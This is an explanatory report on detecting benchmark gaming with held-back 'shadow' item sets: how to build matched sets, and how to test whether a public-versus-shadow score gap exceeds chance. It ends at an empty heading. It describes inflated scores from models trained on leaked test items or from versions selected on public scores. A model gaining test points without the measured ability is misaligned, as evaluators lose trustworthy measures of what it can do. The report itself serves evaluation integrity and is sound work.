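# Shadow item sets and public-versus-shadow gap tests for detecting benchmark gaming

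## What a shadow track is and what it is meant to catch

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI systems to compare them. Suppose a language model correctly answers 84% of a benchmark's 1,000 published questions and 78% of another 300 questions of the same kind, which the benchmark's makers wrote but never released. What could explain the six-point gap?

The model may have scored higher on the 1,000 published questions because some of them were in its training data, along with their answers. Its developers may also have built forty versions and released the one that did best on those questions. Or the 300 unreleased questions may simply be harder, and with so few of them, the gap could be partly due to chance. We can't tell from the two scores alone which explanation is right, but someone who saw only the 84% wouldn't know there was a gap to investigate.

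An *item* is one question or task and its scoring rule. The *public track* contains the items that developers can see or can repeatedly get scores on during development. The *shadow track*, or shadow set, contains items that the benchmark's makers keep from developers and score alongside the public ones. The *gap* is a system's public score minus its shadow score, here 84 − 78 = 6 percentage points. The *construct*, a term from educational testing, is the ability that people take the score to measure, such as arithmetic reasoning or software repair.

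Haimes, Wenner and colleagues explain in *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) that the comparison depends on two properties of the held-back items. First, they come from the same distribution as the public items, so a system that never had any contact with the benchmark should score the same on both, within sampling error. Second, they stay hidden during development, so nothing in the system can depend on them. If the scores differ by more than sampling error, the cause must be direct or indirect contact with the public items. A shadow set that comes from the same distribution is called a *matched* shadow set, and a poorer match makes the argument weaker.

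Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, distinguish a benchmark's content (prompts, answer keys, scoring rules) from its design (the construct it is meant to measure and the evidence that ties scores to that construct). A matched shadow set changes the questions but keeps the design, so any flaw in the design affects both tracks.

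### Other names for the same arrangement

"Shadow track" is not a standard term. Haimes and colleagues call the shadow set a "holdout" and the public-versus-shadow gap "benchmark inflation". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) uses "matched control set" and "inflation gap". The US standards institute NIST tests face recognition on "sequestered" data, and educational testers use the term "secure items".

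Most builders of AI benchmarks call their shadow items "private". *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions, has 2,500 public questions and a private test set. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) randomly splits 1,000 tool-use tasks into a public and a private half. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) released 615 of the 820 reasoning problems in *GIM* and kept 205 private. They call the split a "built-in contamination diagnostic", using the field's usual word for exposure. They first scored their models while all 820 problems were still private, so later gaps can be compared with a baseline free of exposure.

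Some of the names are misleading. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, calls its published part the "validation split" and its secret part the "test split". *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of software repairs, has 731 public problems and two private sets. Only the private set of 858 problems that mirror the public ones is a shadow track in the sense used here. The other set has 276 problems from the code of startup companies, which is a different population. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses "shadow model" to mean a stand-in model that researchers train on known data to learn how a model behaves on text it has seen.

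### Three ways to gain points without the ability

*Exposure* means that benchmark items, their answers or close variants reach a system during its development. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives a clear example from HumanEval, a public set of short programming exercises. Given one problem, Baidu's base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it and then wrote out the next four problems in the test set, in order, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original ("examble"). Over many such runs, the model reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval this way.

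Training on test items can raise a model's score even when the wording has been changed. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a model with 13 billion parameters to GPT-4's level. A gap between public and shadow scores can reveal both verbatim and rephrased exposure, because only the public items have leaked. It will miss exposure that affects both tracks. The paper describes a private clinical-genomics benchmark whose questions come from published case reports. No item leaks, but the reports are in the training data, so scores on two tracks built from them would rise together.

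*Adaptive overfitting* can happen even if no test items leak. Developers try a change, keep it if the public score goes up, and repeat. Some of the changes they keep are real improvements, and others were just lucky on those particular items. On 1,000 items, a system whose true success rate is 84% will typically score about a point above or below that (the standard error is 1.2 points). If twenty equally good versions vary independently by that much, the best of them will on average score about two points above its true rate. The real figure is smaller because versions of one system tend to fail on the same items.

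Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, addresses this problem by scoring every submission on both a public leaderboard and a private one that entrants do not see while they compete (*Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that in one contest, a widely available adapter, a small trained add-on to a language model, scored 0.856 in public and 0.832 in private. The entrant's best private score, 0.860, came from a submission that scored only 0.844 in public, so anyone choosing by public score would have passed it over. In a muscle-imaging challenge, however, one entry's larger design decisions held up on the private images, while those that affected the challenge's score by less than about 0.01 did not (*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, 2026).

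Developers can overfit in this way to items they have never seen. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated score reports on a fixed test set as "a slow information leak" and cites the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition whose organisers had by 2024 reported roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. This report therefore counts secret items as public once developers repeatedly receive scores on them. A gap between public and shadow scores can reveal adaptive overfitting as long as the shadow scores are not fed back to developers.

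*Construct gaming* exploits features that the items share. Suppose the writers of a multiple-choice benchmark tend to make the correct option the longest. A system tuned towards long options gains as much on the 300 shadow items as on the 1,000 public ones, because the same people wrote both sets. A matched shadow set cannot reveal this kind of gaming, since the matching reproduces the writers' habit.

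Training on leaked items can have the same effect. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained a model on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the untouched half. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but that benchmark is a weak control because the model scored near chance on it. So a gap between public and shadow scores can reveal exposure to leaked items, but sometimes exposure will not produce a gap.

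As rough bookkeeping, then:

> gap = exposure + adaptive overfitting + extra difficulty of the shadow items + chance

The ability itself drops out, because it earns the same points on both tracks, and so does construct gaming. Go back to the model with 84% and 78%, and suppose that its ability alone would earn 74% on either track. Exposure adds four points in public and lucky selection adds two. Familiarity with the benchmark's habits adds four on both sides. The gap is six points and the public score is ten too high. (Real gains do not add so neatly, since nobody can win the same item twice.)

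The sum also shows why *NitiBench+* goes too far in stating that a new model with a validation score far ahead of its test score "has seen the validation split". The model may have seen it, but selection on the public score would produce the same gap, and so would an agent that looked up the published answers on the web during the test. Angulo and colleagues class this last case separately from anything that happens in training.

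### Private benchmarks, refreshed benchmarks and exposure detectors

A wholly private benchmark also uses secret items, but it has no public score to compare with the secret one. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards work this way. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* also keeps the subject of the test secret. It has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch will not name the game, so that developers cannot easily prepare for it. Keeping the game secret is a defence against construct gaming that a shadow track lacks.

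Keeping test items secret makes a test harder for outsiders to trust, since they cannot check what it measures. Truong and colleagues would keep the items secret but publish the design, as the College Board does with the SAT, the American college admissions test. Secrecy also does not end overfitting. *CapBencher*, a proposal for publishing benchmarks without their full answers, notes that developers who submit to a private test still learn from the scores. If the test produces only one score per system, nobody can detect this overfitting.

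Regularly refreshing a benchmark is a way to avoid exposure rather than measure it. LiveBench, which *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites as an example, draws its questions from recent sources. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) applies the same idea to SWE-bench, the best-known test of software repair. The same methods under the same settings scored far lower on the fresh tasks than on the old ones. That difference is not necessarily a public-versus-shadow gap, because the new tasks come from other years and partly from other projects, and may be harder.

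A comparison within the fresh set is more informative. The best system solved 22.96% of tasks from projects already in SWE-bench and 18.89% of tasks from other projects, although the other projects were generally simpler. The gap looks like an effect of familiarity with the old projects, but the two groups of tasks were not matched.

Researchers use exposure detectors for a different purpose, to find out whether the system saw the items. They look for signs that the system assigns unusually high probability to a benchmark's wording, can finish a half-quoted question, or produces whole items unprompted, as ERNIE did. These signs are hard to interpret. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) cites a study of 25 models by Zarzecki and colleagues in which only 201 of 335 audit outcomes (60%) were correct.

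Even a perfect detector of which items a system had seen would not measure the gap between public and shadow scores, because the system might have solved some of those items anyway. Haimes and colleagues compared the two kinds of measurement for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. In an earlier test by Deng and colleagues, the models with smaller gaps restored a larger share of masked answer options exactly, at 10% for GPT-3.5, 12% for GPT-4 and 15% for Mistral 7B. Haimes and colleagues say that three models are too few to establish a trend, but nobody could have predicted these gaps from the restoration rates.

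The "Anti-Hack" score in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* comes closest to combining the two. It counts every detected leaked item as wrong, which lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmark entries from 85.17 to 68.55. This assumes the model would have failed all of those items without the leak, so the detected leaks raised the average by at most about 16.6 points.

### Why two scores are attractive evidence

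The shadow comparison needs little more than two scores for each system. An evaluator does not have to search the training data, which companies rarely publish, or inspect the model's weights or token probabilities. Jarmak argues for the comparison because evaluators can observe a change in performance on comparable unseen work, but have no reliable ground truth for whether a model has seen a particular item.

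The comparison also covers the whole system, including the scaffolding around the model, meaning its prompts, tools and retry rules. *SWE-rebench* (2025) points out that developers often tune this scaffolding on subsets of SWE-bench. This tuning leaves nothing in the model's weights for a detector to find, but it can raise the public score and so open a gap with the shadow score.

The evaluator must be able to run the system. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, has a private split whose protection applies "only for entries we can re-run". Someone also has to write the items, which Patel and colleagues estimate takes about 11 person-hours per problem, or about 2,250 hours for the 205 they held back. Haimes and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers withhold some items from the start, routinely compare scores on the public and withheld items, and retire the benchmark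 once the gap is statistically significant. They concede that this puts a heavy burden on the makers, and in 2024 they knew of no platform that would make it easy.

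## Building a shadow set that matches the public one

Comparing public and shadow scores requires matching sets of items. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) offers a usable standard: an analyst who sees only an item's text should do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from.

Benchmark makers commonly try to meet that standard by splitting their items at random before release, writing a matching set after release, generating variants of the public items, or collecting items that first appeared after the systems' training ended. Only the random split makes the public and shadow sets alike by design.

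### A random split before release

Suppose the makers write 1,300 items and a computer picks 300 of them at random for the shadow track. The two tracks then have the same expected mix of topics, difficulty, phrasing and answer-key errors, as well as of features nobody thought to check. They will still differ somewhat by chance, but a standard formula gives the likely size of those differences. The other three methods assign items by a writer's judgment or by date, and no formula gives the size of the differences that result.

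Braun trained classifiers to identify which of two sets an item came from, using only its text. Other researchers had randomly split PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and the classifier was right about 51% of the time on that split, close to guessing. On WikiMIA, which pairs Wikipedia text from before a cutoff date with text from after it, the classifier was right 86% of the time.

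A random split can still make one set harder than the other. Suppose 30% of the 1,300 items are hard, and a system gets 95% of the easy items right but only 50% of the hard ones. The shadow track will contain about 90 hard items, give or take 7. Seven extra hard items would put the system's shadow score about 1.4 points below its public score, even without any exposure. Makers can prevent this by *stratifying*, or sorting the items by topic and difficulty and then splitting each group at random.

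Bandi and colleagues split their tool-use tasks randomly, and 19 of 20 models scored higher on the public half. A gap that nearly all models share could come from exposure or from a slightly easier public half, and Bandi and colleagues treat it only as a reason to investigate. Scores from before release avoid this ambiguity. Patel and colleagues recorded such a baseline for 22 models in 47 configurations, using public and private problems with the same spread of difficulty. Each configuration's ability estimates on the two sets were usually close, with a median difference of 0.13 on a scale where the whole leaderboard spans about 3. Benchmark makers can run this check before release, even with the strongest current models.

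A random split can also fail when items are related. If a public question and a shadow question draw on the same document, a system that has seen the public one may have an advantage on both, which would shrink the gap between its scores. Shihab and colleagues advise researchers to record each item's source document and near-duplicates. Makers can then use that record to assign each group of related items to a single track. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) points out that the training and test portions of a single benchmark can differ in difficulty, style or construction, so makers shouldn't assume that an existing split will do.

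### A current example from Thai law

*NitiBench+*, a benchmark of Thai legal questions released in November 2026, uses a stratified split. Its makers divided 1,670 items into a secret test split of 500, a published validation split of 498 and a reserve of 672 to replace the test split if it leaks. The test split has 29 or 30 items from each of 17 areas of law. Within each area, the makers kept the original proportions of items whose cited law is unchanged, amended or repealed. They took at most one item from each group that shares a legal question. They drew the validation split the same way from the remaining items, excluding any that share a legal question with a test item.

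To check that the two splits matched, the makers ran 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on both in three settings, including from memory and with a search tool. Scores on the two splits differed by 0.05 on average on a ten-point scale, and by 0.16 at most. The validation split was released with the same report, so the models had presumably not trained on it. However, none of the 13 scored above 5.83 in any setting, while the best model on the leaderboard scored 7.78 with the search tool. If one split contained more items that only strong models can solve, this check would not detect it.

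The reserve cannot supply another test split with the same balance, because the first two splits use up nearly all of the 56 items in the smallest area, securities and finance. The reserve also contains the items that the makers left out of the validation split because they shared a question with a test item, so if the test split leaks, those questions leak too.

### Twins, variants and newly dated items

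Most existing benchmarks have no random shadow set, because their makers published every item. Evaluators then have to build one afterwards.

Evaluators can write a twin, a set of new items built the same way as the original. A model cannot have trained on these items if its training ended before they circulated. But the writers have to match the original on everything that affects difficulty, and they may not know what that is. For software repair, Jarmak lists the programming language, the size of the codebase, the expected size of the fix and the amount of searching needed to find the right file, among other features. She says the distributions of these features should overlap, not just have equal averages. An engineer should also be able to defend the individual pairs of items, and the conclusion should hold when the worst pairs are removed.

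Variants of public items take less work to make. An evaluator can change the names and numbers in a public arithmetic problem to get a new item on the same topic in the same format, then compare results on the two. But a system that has seen the original may also have an advantage on the variant, which makes the gap too small. A change can also make the item harder, which makes the gap too large. One problem by Patel and colleagues adapts the old puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, adding weight limits that rule out the textbook solution. A system that solves the original puzzle but fails this one may have memorised the original, or it may struggle with five constraints at once.

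To guard against exposure, evaluators can use items too new to have been in a model's training data. Under Jarmak's rule, an item is eligible for a model only if it first became public after the model's training cutoff. For a model with a cutoff of June 2025, a software issue from August is eligible and one from May is not, even if the evaluator adds both to the benchmark in September. Eligibility has to be checked for each model, since a set that qualifies for one may include items published before another's cutoff. Developers may also give a cutoff date without disclosing whether later fine-tuning used newer material.

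A later date does not make the shadow items similar to the public ones, as the 86% on WikiMIA shows. The collection process can also shift scores. If the evaluator's setup lacks software that a task needs, every system fails that task, and a lenient filter lets in trivial tasks that every system passes.

### A twin for TruthfulQA

Haimes and colleagues wrote the most thoroughly checked shadow set among these examples, for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. They call it a "retro-holdout" because it serves as the held-out set that TruthfulQA's creators never reserved.

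TruthfulQA used a version of GPT-3 to filter its first questions, discarding those the model answered correctly, and then added more questions without filtering them. That version of GPT-3 is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the filtering. Haimes and colleagues therefore set the filtered questions aside and released a shadow set for one category of the unfiltered questions, Misconceptions.

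For each new question, they recommend drawing a public question at random and writing another with a similar topic and sentence structure, without copying it. Under their guide, writers begin by listing the original set's recurring patterns. In TruthfulQA, for example, many questions start with "What happens if", the United States comes up more than any other country, and the option "I have no comment" is almost always correct when it appears. Writers should also match the original's number of answer options and even its kinds of mistakes, and avoid events after its release. The team wrote the items without language models so that no model could bias the results. They compared their drafts with the original by word frequency and text similarity, and revised them until the new set passed four checks.

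| Check | Method | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Three models trained before TruthfulQA's release answered both sets | Differences of 1.3 ± 2.8 points (GPT-NeoX 20B), 1.2 ± 7.4 (Babbage-002) and 3.3 ± 8.0 (Davinci-002) | 0 points |
| Embedding similarity | Compare how alike the items within each set are | 6.67 ± 1.86% for the public set | Above 5% |
| Trained classifier | BERT, a small language model, guessed which set each item came from | 53.7 ± 3.3% correct | 50% |
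| Human judges | 23 people picked the twin's item out of three, 230 times in all | 31.3 ± 7.1% correct | 33.3% |

The embedding check represented each item's meaning as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts got similar numbers. The team measured the average similarity between items within a set, then shuffled the items between the two sets 10,000 times to see how often chance alone gave a value as extreme as the real one. The check would have failed if this happened in fewer than 5% of shuffles. For the human check, each judge first studied ten labelled examples from each set. GPT-4o did the same task and was right 28% of the time, also no better than guessing.

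The team then scored 20 models on both sets, using the same prompts and rotating the order of the answer options. Some models scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. Models with inflated scores included commercial ones from OpenAI and Anthropic and open ones such as Mistral, Gemma and Phi-2. These results describe models of that time, and the shadow set is valid only for models whose training ended before January 2024, when parts of it appeared on the web.

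### What the four checks can rule out

The four checks do not fully support Haimes and colleagues' conclusion that any statistically significant gap must come from some form of gaming. When a check finds no difference, the sets may be alike, or the check may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference. A shadow set with only a handful of items would easily pass all four checks, because almost no difference reaches significance in so small a set.

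The difficulty check matters most, since a harder shadow set would produce a gap by itself. Davinci-002's scores differed by 3.3 points with a margin of error of 8.0, which is compatible with a true difference of about 11 points in one direction. The largest gap, 16 points, exceeds that, but Mistral 7B's 8.5-point gap does not. GPT-NeoX 20B sets a tighter limit of about 4 points.

However, all three models were much weaker than the best of the 20, and a weak model can score the same on two sets that differ in difficulty. Haimes and colleagues compare this to a primary-school pupil who sits two mathematics tests, one covering the whole school curriculum and the other covering the lower grades plus university material. The pupil may get the same score on both, although the hardest questions on the second are much harder. To raise the old models' scores, the team gave them worked examples and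 a more helpful prompt and let them pick several answers. This reduces the problem, but the check is still of little use for questions that only a model like GPT-4 could answer.

The shadow set only narrowly passed the embedding check, scoring 6.67% with a margin of error that extends below the 5% threshold. Fifty published items from GSM1k, a privately written twin of an arithmetic benchmark, failed the same check at 3.02%. Because the team revised the shadow set until it passed, it may have passed partly by luck, just as developers who choose a version of a system by its public score may choose a lucky one. A further check not used in the revisions would guard against this.

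The study is still good evidence that some models of its time had inflated scores on these questions, because a mismatch large enough to explain 16 points would probably have shown up in at least one check. The study is weaker evidence for the size of any one model's inflation, and it covers only one part of one benchmark. Jarmak warns against using the 16 points to correct coding scores.

Other published checks are much looser. *MMBU* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical images, includes a map on which the public and private images occupy many of the same regions. The paper cautions that this overlap does not establish equal distributions or difficulty.

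A stricter approach, called an equivalence test, is to decide in advance how large a mismatch is tolerable, say 3 points, and to accept the shadow set only if the data rule out a larger one. For a model that answers half the items correctly, this takes about 1,500 items in each set, even if the two scores are identical. Few evaluators have the resources to write a shadow set that large. Benchmark makers who randomly split their items into public and shadow sets before release do not need this test.

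### A specification for a new benchmark

Makers who want 1,000 public items, 300 shadow items and 300 in reserve could proceed as follows.

1. Write all 1,600 items before deciding which track any of them will join, with the same writers and the same rules throughout. Patel and colleagues asked their experts for original problems with a definite answer, a suitable difficulty and content that does not go out of date.

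2. Check every answer key and scoring rule before the split. Jarmak describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs that 93 developers had already screened. OpenAI examined 138 of the tasks and found faulty tests in 59.4% of them. Errors on one track only are especially harmful. If 5% of the public items had wrong keys and the shadow items had none, a clean system that would otherwise score 84% on both would lose about four points in public, enough to hide a real gap. Makers who later correct one track should therefore audit the other in the same way.

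3. Put related items into groups, sort the groups by topic and difficulty, and assign them at random within each category. The reserve needs its share of every category too. Trial runs can supply the difficulty estimates, on models of varying strength that run on the makers' own machines.

4. Before publishing anything, score several strong systems on the public and shadow tracks and record the gaps. Train a classifier to tell the two tracks apart from their text, as Braun did, and publish the result. *AgentFairBench* also attaches a content hash, a short fingerprint of the text, to every profile in its test, which makes later changes detectable.

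5. Use the same prompts, tools, retry rules and grader on both tracks, and run them at about the same time. The grader matters more than one might expect. The five AI graders that Patel and colleagues compared differed in leniency by up to 8.2 points, so a change of grader between tracks could create a larger gap than the six points between 84% and 78%.

6. Never send the reserve items to any outside system. That includes commercial models that draft, rephrase or grade items, as well as the systems under test. The reserve of *NitiBench+* would not qualify, because Claude models extracted the items from court decisions and three commercial models graded answers to all 1,670. Patel and colleagues rely on agreements that bar providers from training on their problems, but outsiders have no easy way to verify that a provider keeps to them.

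## Testing whether the gap is larger than chance

Even if the two tracks match perfectly, a system with no prior exposure to the benchmark will rarely get the same score on both, because each track is only a sample of the questions its makers could have written. A significance test assumes that the system's true success rate is the same on both kinds of item (the null hypothesis) and estimates how often sampling alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

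For items scored right or wrong, the gap and its standard error are

> d = p_public − p_shadow
>
> SE(d) = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and n₁ are the score and number of items on the public track, and p₂ and n₂ are those on the shadow track. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same calculation for two models that answered different random subsets of a benchmark, and it works equally well for one system on two sets of items.

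For the model that scored 84% on 1,000 public items and 78% on 300 shadow items, the public term is 0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000 = 0.000134 and the shadow term is 0.78 × 0.22 / 300 = 0.000572. The square root of their sum is 0.0266, so the standard error is about 2.7 points. Dividing the 6-point gap by the standard error gives z = 2.3. If the null hypothesis were true, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2.4% of the time. This p-value is below the customary 5%, so the gap is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 2.66, or roughly 1 to 11 points.

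The interval is more informative than whether the result is significant, because these data are compatible with both a 1-point gap, which would hardly matter, and an 11-point gap, which would discredit the score. A significant result only makes chance an unlikely explanation. Exposure, adaptive overfitting or a harder shadow set could still have caused the gap.

### Small tracks and Fisher's exact test

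The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is poor for small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 items, 95% confidence intervals for a single score contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. They advise against using the approximation below a few hundred items.

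Fisher's exact test avoids it. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) applied the same logic to Kaggle competitions. It held a submission's total number of errors fixed and calculated how often the public and private scores would differ by at least the observed amount if the test items were split at random into parts of the original sizes. In the running example, the model got 1,074 of 1,300 items right. Random splits would put about 248 of those correct answers in the shadow track on average, and the actual number was 234. A difference at least that unusual occurs in about 2% of random splits, so the exact test and the formula agree here.

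The simple formula and Fisher's test can disagree when the tracks are small. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It has 28 of the 48 problems in the benchmark's hardest tier, with solutions, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the 28 and 55% on the 20, and describes the difference as not statistically significant. The simple formula gives p = 0.03, which would be significant, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.07. Fisher's test is conservative, meaning that its false-alarm rate is below the nominal 5%, so this is probably borderline evidence from very few problems.

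That gap is also the opposite of what exposure would produce, since the model did better on problems OpenAI had not seen. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 5 of the 28 exposed problems and 10 of the 20 held-back ones, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that there is "no evidence of over-fitting". This is true, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.03 for the reversed gap, which suggests that the held-back problems are easier for these models. An easier shadow set could hide a real effect of exposure, so there is good reason to use a two-sided test, which detects gaps in either direction, even when inflation is the only worry.

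### How many items a test needs

*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if it exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. For two tracks of equal size, the number of items needed in each is

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 to 80% power. At about 80% accuracy, a 10-point gap takes about 250 items per track, a 5-point gap about 1,000 and a 3-point gap about 2,800. Halving the gap quadruples the number of items.

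Most benchmarks have far more public items than shadow items, so the number of shadow items limits how small a gap the test can detect. The next table gives the smallest gap detectable with 80% power, again at about 80% accuracy.

| Shadow items | With 1,000 public items | With unlimited public items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.8 points | 11.2 points |
| 300 | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,000 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
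| 3,000 | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |

A 100-item shadow set can reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more, no matter how large the public track is. In the running example, the 300 shadow items contribute about four fifths of the variance in the measured gap. If the true gap were 6 points, repeating the test with fresh items would give a significant result only about 62% of the time.

Low power also inflates the gaps that reach significance. With a standard error of 2.7 points, no gap below 5.2 points is significant. If the true gap were 3 points, the test would usually miss it, and when the test did detect it, the estimate would be at least 2.2 points too high. If evaluators report only significant gaps, published gaps from small shadow sets are therefore likely to be exaggerated.

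These numbers look demanding compared with the usual advice for comparing models. Miller calculates that about 970 questions can be enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models. That is possible because both models answer the same questions, so a hard question lowers both scores and its effect on the difference largely cancels out. A public-versus-shadow test compares scores on different questions, so these effects don't cancel. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for HumanEval, which has 164 problems, and a model that scores 50%. Two scores on different problems must differ by 11 points to be significant, while two models' scores on the same problems must differ by about 8. Averaging many runs lowers these thresholds to 8 points for different problems and between 2 and 4 points for the same problems.

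Roelofs and colleagues warn that with very large test sets, even tiny systematic differences produce small p-values. In one Kaggle contest on predicting insurance purchases, the public and private test sets together had 198,856 examples. At the contest's accuracy of around 55%, a gap of half a percentage point would be significant. With test sets this large, the argument has to rest on the size of the gap.

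### MS MARCO's 45 private queries

MS MARCO, a benchmark for search engines, had one of the most lopsided comparisons, because entrants to its document-ranking leaderboard submitted results for 5,793 queries that counted towards their public score and only 45 that did not. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (*MS MARCO*, 2021) used bootstrapping to test how stable the rankings were. They drew a new set of queries from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and ranked the entries again, repeating this 1,000 times. On the public queries, the leading entry came first in 91.2% of the trials and never fell below third.

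Its rank varied much more on the 45 private queries. It averaged about third or fourth, depending on the metric, with the same kind of relevance labels as the public queries, and fifth or sixth with more detailed labels from NIST's assessors.

Does this drop show overfitting? Craswell and colleagues thought not. The entry came from an institution that had submitted only twice, and they doubted that an entry at the top through overfitting alone would still be in the top five of forty. Both points count against the idea that the entry was worthless outside the public queries. They say less about whether its score was modestly inflated, and 45 queries could not have settled that. If scores vary equally from query to query on both sides, the private queries account for 99% of the variance in the gap. With only 450 public queries instead of 5,793, its standard error would have been less than 5%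 larger. Ranks are also a poor measure here, because an entry in first place can only move down when the scores become noisier. (The private queries were not a random sample either, since NIST chose queries that were neither too easy nor too hard.)

### Items that share a source

The formula treats every item as independent, but questions about the same passage are not, and neither are repairs to the same software repository, because a system that understands the source tends to do well on all of them. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was three times the simple one, so the 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction increased the standard error by only 10%.

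A standard approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same source. If every repository in the running example supplied five items and ρ were 0.3, the variance would be 2.2 times as large and the standard error would be 3.9 points instead of 2.7. The z value would fall to 1.5, the interval would run from about −2 to 14 points, and the gap would no longer be significant.

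With real results, evaluators can estimate the standard error with a bootstrap that resamples whole sources. The free software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides this bootstrap along with the other standard tests. The bootstrap still needs a fair number of sources. Roelofs and colleagues set aside one contest with about 4,000 test items because the items were brain recordings from only seven people. For small sets, Bowyer and colleagues found that even the clustered version of the normal formula gave intervals that were too narrow, and that a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each source did better.

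Evaluators can check their standard errors by testing for a difference where none should exist, a method borrowed from laboratory measurement. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, does this by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. For a shadow test, evaluators can randomly divide the public track's sources into two parts, test the "gap" between them, and repeat this many times. About 5% of the results should be significant. If 20% are, the standard error is too small. All items from a source must stay in the same part, because assigning items individually would spread every source over both parts and hide the problem.

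### Repeated runs

Most language models give different answers when asked the same question twice. Wang separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions sampled. The simple formula covers both if the evaluator runs each item once.

Running each item several times is worthwhile, but it can lead to two mistakes. One is to count every run as a new item. In the running example, five runs per item would then look like 5,000 public and 1,500 shadow items, and z would rise from 2.3 to 5.0 even though no questions were added. The other is to report the spread between runs as the margin of error. A system that always gave the same answers would have no spread, but it would still score differently on another 300 questions.

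The correct method is to average the runs for each item and calculate the standard error from those averages. If half the variance in the running example came from prediction noise, four runs per item would cut the standard error from 2.7 to 2.1 points. More runs could not bring it below 1.9, because averaging does not reduce the data noise. Still, adding runs is often the improvement that takes the least work, given that Patel and colleagues needed about 11 hours for each new problem. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, so that it nearly always gives its most likely answer, is not a substitute. Miller shows that this can change the score itself, and in one of his examples it triples the variance that averaging cannot remove.

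### Scores near 100%

If a system answers all 50 items of a shadow track correctly, the simple formula gives that score a standard error of zero, even though 50 correct answers can't establish that the system never fails. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 93% to 100%. Newcombe's method combines two Wilson intervals into one for the gap. On the running example it gives 1.1 to 11.5 points, almost the same as the simple formula, so there is little reason not to use it throughout.

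High scores also leave little room for a gap, and no interval can fix that. A system that would score 98% without seeing the public items can gain at most two points from exposure, even if its developers trained it on every public answer. On a nearly solved benchmark, a small gap is therefore very weak evidence about whether the items leaked.

### Many systems at once

If an evaluator tests 20 clean systems at the 5% level, on average one will show a significant gap by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. Holm's method keeps that probability to at most 5%. It requires the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The running example's p-value of 0.024 would not pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged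 systems. It suits a first screening, but Holm's method is better before publicly naming a developer.

Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to the 36 pairwise comparisons among nine models' published scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. GPT-3.5 Turbo led Llama 3 8B by 1.3 points on 14,042 questions. The p-value for that lead was about 0.02 when tested alone and 0.065 after the correction. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking lost significance in this way.

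Systems scored on the same two tracks do not give independent results, though. A slightly harder shadow track lowers nearly all of their scores, so false alarms occur in clusters. Bandi and colleagues found a 19 to 1 split among twenty models. Twenty fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly only about once in 25,000 attempts, but that probability does not apply to models answering the same questions.

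### "No significant gap" does not mean "no gap"

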